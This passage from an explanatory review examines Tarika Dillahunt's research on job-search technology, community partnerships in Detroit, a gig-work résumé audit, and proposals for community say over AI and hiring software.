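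Dillahunt and Hsiao recruited the 20 participants from people finishing the Review-Me experiment, so these results are not independent of that study, and its high dropout rate had already affected who was in the group. Eleven of the 20 had a bachelor's degree.

She later tried the approach in other settings. Dillahunt's CV lists a 2021 paper on a field deployment of a skills tool in Switzerland, led by Mauro Cherubini. The paper's title mentions "critical concerns" as well as insights. That year she also published a study on what employment centers can teach designers about supporting marginalized job seekers. The 2018 study had called for research on such organizations because technology might extend the help they already give. She also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Ogbonnaya-Ogburu, Sanders and others on designing online job-search tools for people returning from prison. The first Review-Me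 pilot had shown that a general résumé tool had significant limits for people with criminal records.

### What a language model adds

Language models can now do much of what Review-Me needed human reviewers for. In *HeyFriend Helper*, Juarez, Rai and colleagues (2026) worked with Trellus, a Chicago community organization, to build a website for low-income residents of the city. Dillahunt was not involved. Users can create a résumé, upload one for written feedback, and practice interview questions aloud with a model that comments on each answer. They can also ask a chatbot about work, family or local services, and read the site in English, Spanish, Arabic or French. The researchers and Trellus prepared answers to 20 common questions, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to use them, which reduces the risk of it making something up.

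Unlike with the earlier tools, nobody has to wait for a reviewer, and one site covers several stages of the search. But automated feedback lacks the human contact that Review-Me offered. The woman who got interviews after four years said of Review-Me, "It's not like I'm working with a machine". Knowing that a person had read her résumé made her feel less alone.

The evaluation shows that people used the site, but not whether it helped them find work. Over four weeks, 25 participants generated 17 résumés and asked the chatbot 66 questions, about 30% of them by mistake. They played the audio pronunciations of words and phrases 534 times, far more than they used any other feature. In interviews and a focus group, participants said the résumé builder and practice questions were useful. Juarez and colleagues had no control group and did not check the quality of the model's advice or count job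 offers.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, the 2024 model that the chatbot ran on, but a better model would not solve most of the problems that participants described. Some hardly used the site because it worked poorly on a phone. Others did not know where to begin, or wanted it to suggest jobs that matched their skills instead of making them read through unfamiliar occupations. DreamGigs and SkillsIdentifier already ran on phones and started from the user's own past jobs. Trellus had helped choose the content, but job seekers seem to have given corrections only after the site was in use. Co-design should bring out such complaints earlier.

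### Would better tools get people hired?

The studies of Dillahunt's ideas and tools involved between 11 and 23 job seekers each. She and Hsiao defend such samples as normal for interview-based research in their field. Small samples are enough to find out that people have lost their only résumé or cannot understand a list of skills, but finding out whether a tool improves anyone's chances of getting a job would take the randomized trials that she and Putnam called for.

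Her studies also measure confidence more often than hiring. Dillahunt defends this by citing earlier research that links confidence in the job search with persistence and better employment outcomes. This makes confidence a reasonable early measure, but a tool could raise it without improving an application. One Review-Me user expected one star for everything and got at least four. She may have been underestimating herself, but if the reviewers were being kind, she may have sent out a weak résumé with more confidence.

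Employers could help settle this, even in a small study. Dillahunt cites a month-long trial of VidCoach, an app that teaches interview skills through video. Researchers randomly assigned 15 autistic students to use the app or not, and employers rated their mock interviews before and after the trial. The students who used the app improved significantly. Her team could have asked recruiters to compare résumés from before and after job seekers used Review-Me, without telling them which was which.

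The hardest objection is that better-prepared applicants still face the same employers and filters. Résumé advice can help someone whom a filter rejects for leaving out a relevant skill, but not someone whom a model scores on how they play a game or ranks below an equally qualified applicant because of their name. One HeyFriend Helper participant raised a related worry, asking whether AI would produce the kind of résumé a particular employer wants. And if there are no more vacancies than before, an applicant who gets a job may be taking one that another applicant would have gotten.

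Dillahunt and Lu write that low-resource job seekers face a structural disadvantage that DreamGigs "cannot completely resolve". The 2018 study suggests that researchers have rarely tried to tackle employment discrimination with new tools, perhaps because technology cannot fix it. Seven of the 15 DreamGigs participants named transport as a barrier to work, and even a well-matched job was of little use to them if no bus went there.

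## How does she want workers and communities to shape automation?

Dillahunt wants the people a technology will affect to help decide what it is for and whether anyone should build it. Researchers and employers made most of those decisions for her job-search tools. Since about 2021, she has focused more on partnerships with community organizations in Detroit, and some of these partnerships were never meant to produce software.

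### Research with equal partners

In community-based participatory research, which comes from public health, community organizations work as equal partners with researchers from the first research question to the publication of results. Zachary Rowe, who directs Friends of Parkside, a community organization at a Detroit public housing site, said in the 2022 Microsoft Research podcast that researchers used to collect survey answers and leave, rarely sharing the data. This put him off research for years, until public health researchers from the University of Michigan offered groups like his a say at every stage.

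In the same podcast, Dillahunt said she looks for partners who already share her goals, such as creating jobs or improving transport. She and her partners agree on a general direction, work out research questions that help both sides, and plan for a long collaboration. What they learn may inform a technology, but it doesn't have to. She contrasted this with user-centered and participatory design, which she said begin with the technology.

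This goes further than consulting users, because equal partners can reject the whole idea. A company might ask job seekers which of two layouts they prefer for an application form, but they couldn't decide that the company shouldn't use the form at all. Rowe said part of residents' power comes from being able to refuse to give researchers the data they need. He added that the problem is often the university rather than the researcher, because ethics boards and other offices may not understand why community members are on a research team.

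### Imagining other economies

In August and September 2021, Dillahunt put this approach into practice with Detroit Action, which organizes low-income Black and brown residents around housing and economic justice. *Eliciting Alternative Economic Futures with Working-Class Detroiters* (Dillahunt, Lu and Velazquez, 2023) describes five weekly online workshops on what a better economy might look like. Co-author Joanna Velazquez was an organizer at Detroit Action. The researchers wanted to know what part technology might play in such an economy, and Detroit Action wanted to build political power among working-class residents.

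The study had 22 participants, 17 of whom attended at least three sessions. Of the 18 who answered questions about themselves, 13 were Black, 14 were women and nine earned less than $30,000 a year. Their occupations ranged from daycare provider and patient transporter to policy analyst and tech worker. Few seem to have been unemployed.

The workshops used speculative design, in which people imagine possible futures to bring out what they value. Participants first watched clips from the television series *Black Mirror*, including one about a society where a person's social rating determines their standing. Over the next two weeks, they voted on their values, discussed their community's strengths, and imagined futures in which technology supported or exploited those strengths. In the fourth week, two groups each designed an economy, deciding what people would exchange, who would count as a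 worker, and how workers would make a living.

The participants came up with three economies. Community Capitalism keeps buying and selling but directs profits toward fair wages and local needs. In one participant's example, a woman earns money doing a neighbor's laundry and gives some of it to her husband, a barber, who buys clippers and starts cutting hair on the porch. Village-Based Childcare provides free housing and values raising children as much as a regular job. In Childcare Collectives, children stay in the neighborhood and learn from relatives and elders. A kind of jobs board would match a child who wants to learn a language with a neighbor who could teach it.

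Participants were open to technology that supported people without replacing them. For example, a robot might watch a child while a parent stepped away, but only if the family chose to have one. Participants worried that technology could advance faster than anyone could judge whether it was right, and asked who would decide what was ethical. Dillahunt and colleagues report no discussion of hiring software. Applied to hiring, the principle of supporting people without replacing them would allow a program that helps a recruiter read applications but not one that rejects people on its own.

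The workshop materials drew on Afrofuturism, which imagines futures from Black history and culture. Researchers use such methods partly because the people who usually imagine technological futures lack racial and class diversity, a problem Lu, Wikstrom and Dillahunt raise in *Contamination, Otherness, and Negotiating Bottom-Up Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Participatory Speculative Design* (2024). The Detroit workbook asked participants to draw on moments when their community had thrived and to think up to 100 years into the past or future.

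Afrofuturism alone may not explain the results. Harrington and Dillahunt (2021), in *Eliciting Tech Futures*, used a similar approach with young Black adults in Chicago, whose utopias still contained racism and poverty. Dillahunt and colleagues suggest that the Detroit group could imagine more because of the timing, the participants' experience of organizing, and Detroit Action's part in the sessions. Detroit Action's role also limits what the study can show, because participants chose their top three values from a list of ten that the organization already held. One of the three was "anti-racism and anti-capitalism." The results are good evidence of what these members wanted, but other working-class Detroiters might have designed something different.

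Velazquez said in the podcast that the workshops, which produced no app, helped members develop a political campaign, the Agenda for a New Economy, which Detroit Action launched that December. Early in 2022, more than 700 residents joined an online meeting with the city council about excessive property tax assessments, one of the campaign's issues. The 2023 paper calls for community governance of technology, with residents involved at every decision point, and says no such system exists. It recommends writing policies with community members but doesn't explain how a community could enforce a decision against a company.

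### Is gig work a way back into employment?

The Detroit participants wanted an alternative to low-wage work. App-based gig work might seem to offer one because it has few entry requirements and flexible hours, and it could also fill a gap on a résumé. In *Does Driving as a Form of "Gig Work" Mitigate … Unemployment Effects?*, the audit summarized in the 2021 brief, Li, Dillahunt and Rosenblat (2019) tested whether employers see gig work as filling that gap.

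They created eight fictitious applicants, four men and four women, all high school graduates. Between November 2018 and March 2019 they sent 1,006 applications for full-time driving jobs in one metropolitan area. Each employer received two résumés. One showed a gap of eight to 12 months since the last job, and the other filled that gap with driving for a ridesharing service.

| Callback rate | Gap in employment | Ridesharing experience |
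|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.30% | 8.24% |
| Men | 13.94% | 12.10% |
| All | 13.12% | 10.13% |

Résumés with ridesharing experience did about three percentage points worse. Li and colleagues call the difference borderline significant, but their p-value was 0.14, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval ran from about seven points worse to one point better, so driving probably didn't help much, but the study doesn't show that it hurt. The difference among women was larger, at four points, but no more certain (p = 0.13).

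Li and colleagues suggest that employers may have expected a gig driver to quit easily, since the driver could always go back to gig work, but they did not ask employers. They also gave every applicant a white-sounding surname, so the results may not carry over to the mostly Black job seekers in Dillahunt's Detroit studies. All the jobs were driving jobs, so the experiment does not show whether gig work helps people move into other occupations.

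The paper's introduction cites a magazine article for the claim that automated systems for sorting large numbers of résumés can hurt the long-term unemployed, but the experiment was not designed to test this. The team dropped about half the vacancies it found because they sent applicants to company websites, where an employer might use its own screening software. The team also did not count an automated message directing an applicant to an online test as a callback.

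Li and colleagues warn that hiring technology is making such audits harder for people outside a company who want to check how it hires. Researchers once mailed thousands of printed résumés, but this team needed separate phone numbers and email accounts for its applicants, had to avoid looking like spammers, and spent at least 60 hours submitting forms, some of which included aptitude questions. They expected AI to make applications more interactive and audits even harder.

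Gig work is also a form of automation, because an app assigns the jobs and often sets the pay. Nonprofit Quarterly's *From Gig Work to Good Work* describes many gig jobs as "survival work" dictated by algorithms, and argues that this work does the most harm to women, young people, communities of color and low-income households. It also criticizes public workforce agencies, which run nearly 2,300 job centers in the United States, for still focusing on traditional employment.

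### Tech workers, time banks and shared skills

Dillahunt's alternatives rely more on neighbors than on platforms. The Community Tech Workers project grew out of the pandemic, when Rowe found that many Parkside residents lacked a device, an internet connection or the skills to use them. He emailed Dillahunt to ask whether she wanted to change the world. Together they began training residents in basic skills, such as joining a video call or uploading a document, so that those residents could teach others.

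They chose not to recruit people who were already good with computers. Rowe thought someone who had just learned would be more patient with a beginner. But some recruits did not know how to turn a computer on, and the team had to consider setting a minimum skill level. Dillahunt wondered whether the word "tech" in the name had discouraged some people. She hoped some workers would go on to IT jobs, while Rowe focused on the basics. The project later expanded to small businesses, and in 2022 the National Science Foundation awarded it about $1.4 million.

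Time banks apply the same idea to services, so an hour spent driving a neighbor to a medical appointment earns an hour of someone else's help. Dillahunt has studied them mainly as a way to cope with poor transport, since members already use them to share cars and arrange rides, including to work. Through a time bank, someone can get to an interview without cash or a credit card. But members have to trust strangers with their safety, and they can't use the hours they earn to pay rent. According to Dillahunt and colleagues, typical members have been older, unemployed white women living alone, so time banks may not yet reach many of the people she works with.

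Dillahunt's 2025 measure of community digital capacity, developed with Julie Hui, Kentaro Toyama and others, treats digital literacy as something a community can share. A test of individuals might give the same low score to two people who cannot upload a résumé, even if one of them lives next door to someone who can help. A collective measure could take that neighbor into account. It could also help show whether Community Tech Workers improve a whole neighborhood's skills, but researchers would need a separate comparison to learn whether residents then get jobs.

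### What she wants from AI developers

Dillahunt made a similar case about AI on a National Academies panel in June 2024, urging developers to share decisions from the outset. She described this as a shift from the traditional participatory design she had practiced. She also pointed out that research funders influence whom researchers work with, and therefore who has power over what they develop.

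Dillahunt's proposal goes beyond gathering opinions, because it would involve the public while a company could still decide not to build a system. Another panelist, Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic, described a process that involved the public at a later stage. People could use an online tool to suggest and debate rules for a model's behavior, and developers then used this input to write new rules and train the model. Ganguli said the result appeared to be less biased, though he wanted outside validation. People outside the company had some influence over the rules, but the developers still wrote them and decided when to ask for input.

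In 2021 she and nine colleagues organized a workshop on designing technology with "the algorithmic imaginations of those who labor". The phrase refers to workers' ideas about how an algorithm behaves and what it rewards. Blind job seekers do something similar when they guess which keywords will get them past a filter. Even if their guesses are wrong, designers can learn from them where a system is confusing and how much effort people waste trying to meet its criteria.

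Her most direct attempt to involve communities in anticipating AI's effects is a project funded by Google. The funding program chose 70 professors in 2023, according to Google Research's *Emerging practices for Society-Centered AI*. As of August 2025, Dillahunt's publication list had no paper with the project's name, though results may have appeared under another title. There is no sign so far that the project has changed an AI system.

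### Can participation change an employer's software?

Participation takes time and is hard to do at the scale of hiring software. The pymetrics games screened millions of applications, while the Detroit workshops involved 22 people. *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that working with communities may be slower and harder to scale, but argues that it is more likely to produce social benefits. It gives the example of a system that Carnegie Mellon computer scientists and Pittsburgh residents built to monitor air pollution. Hiring software is harder to monitor because job seekers need an employer's or vendor's cooperation to examine its ranking model, while anyone can measure the air outside a factory.

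In the podcast, Dillahunt asked what would remain of a project if the funding ended or she left. She suggested that hospitals or grocery delivery companies might pay for Community Tech Workers, since both need customers who can use their online services. This could keep the program going, but it might also shift the workers' attention from residents looking for jobs to the sponsor's needs.

A lack of authority is harder to fix, as Detroit's experience with facial recognition suggests. The city's police began using it in 2017 under a contract made without public input or council approval. After years of organizing by residents, the council passed an ordinance in 2021 requiring community input on surveillance technology. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that officials turned residents' demand for a binding "no" into a constraint they could document and bypass, and the city renewed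 the contract. Residents could at least vote out the council, but rejected applicants have no similar power over a private employer, and anyone who refuses to give it their data loses the chance of a job.

Speakers on another panel at the National Academies workshop described what has given workers more leverage. US screen actors and writers won limits on the use of AI by striking, and unions at the health care company Kaiser Permanente helped design new facilities and their technology. A California law requires warehouses to tell employees their quotas in advance. The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued that disclosure alone achieves little, because few workers have the collective power to act on what they learn. Job seekers usually have even less power, since they don't yet belong to the workforce that could bargain for them. They would probably need laws that require testing of hiring software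 or let applicants challenge its decisions. Dillahunt's methods could help applicants shape those laws, but the laws would have to include a way to enforce them.

### Is low-wage work the right focus?

Dillahunt's focus on low-wage work is easier to defend if automation includes software that manages workers as well as software that replaces them. Speakers at the same workshop described AI that monitors content moderators in Kenya and sets individual pay for ride-hailing drivers. These workers may keep their jobs but lose control over their breaks, pace or earnings. But AI also threatens people in skilled and sometimes well-paid occupations, as the strikes by actors and writers show.

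The recent studies of hiring algorithms also mostly cover better-paid work. Most of the pymetrics jobs were white-collar, and the 2024 experiment comparing recruiters with AI covered only technology jobs. This pattern reflects where researchers could get data, so it doesn't show which jobs AI is changing most. Dillahunt's research doesn't answer that question either, because the gig-work experiment and the Detroit workshops took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and did not compare occupations. Her stronger reason for focusing on low-wage workers is that they have less money to fall back on if software cuts their pay or rejects their applications. That reason holds even if AI changes other people's jobs more.
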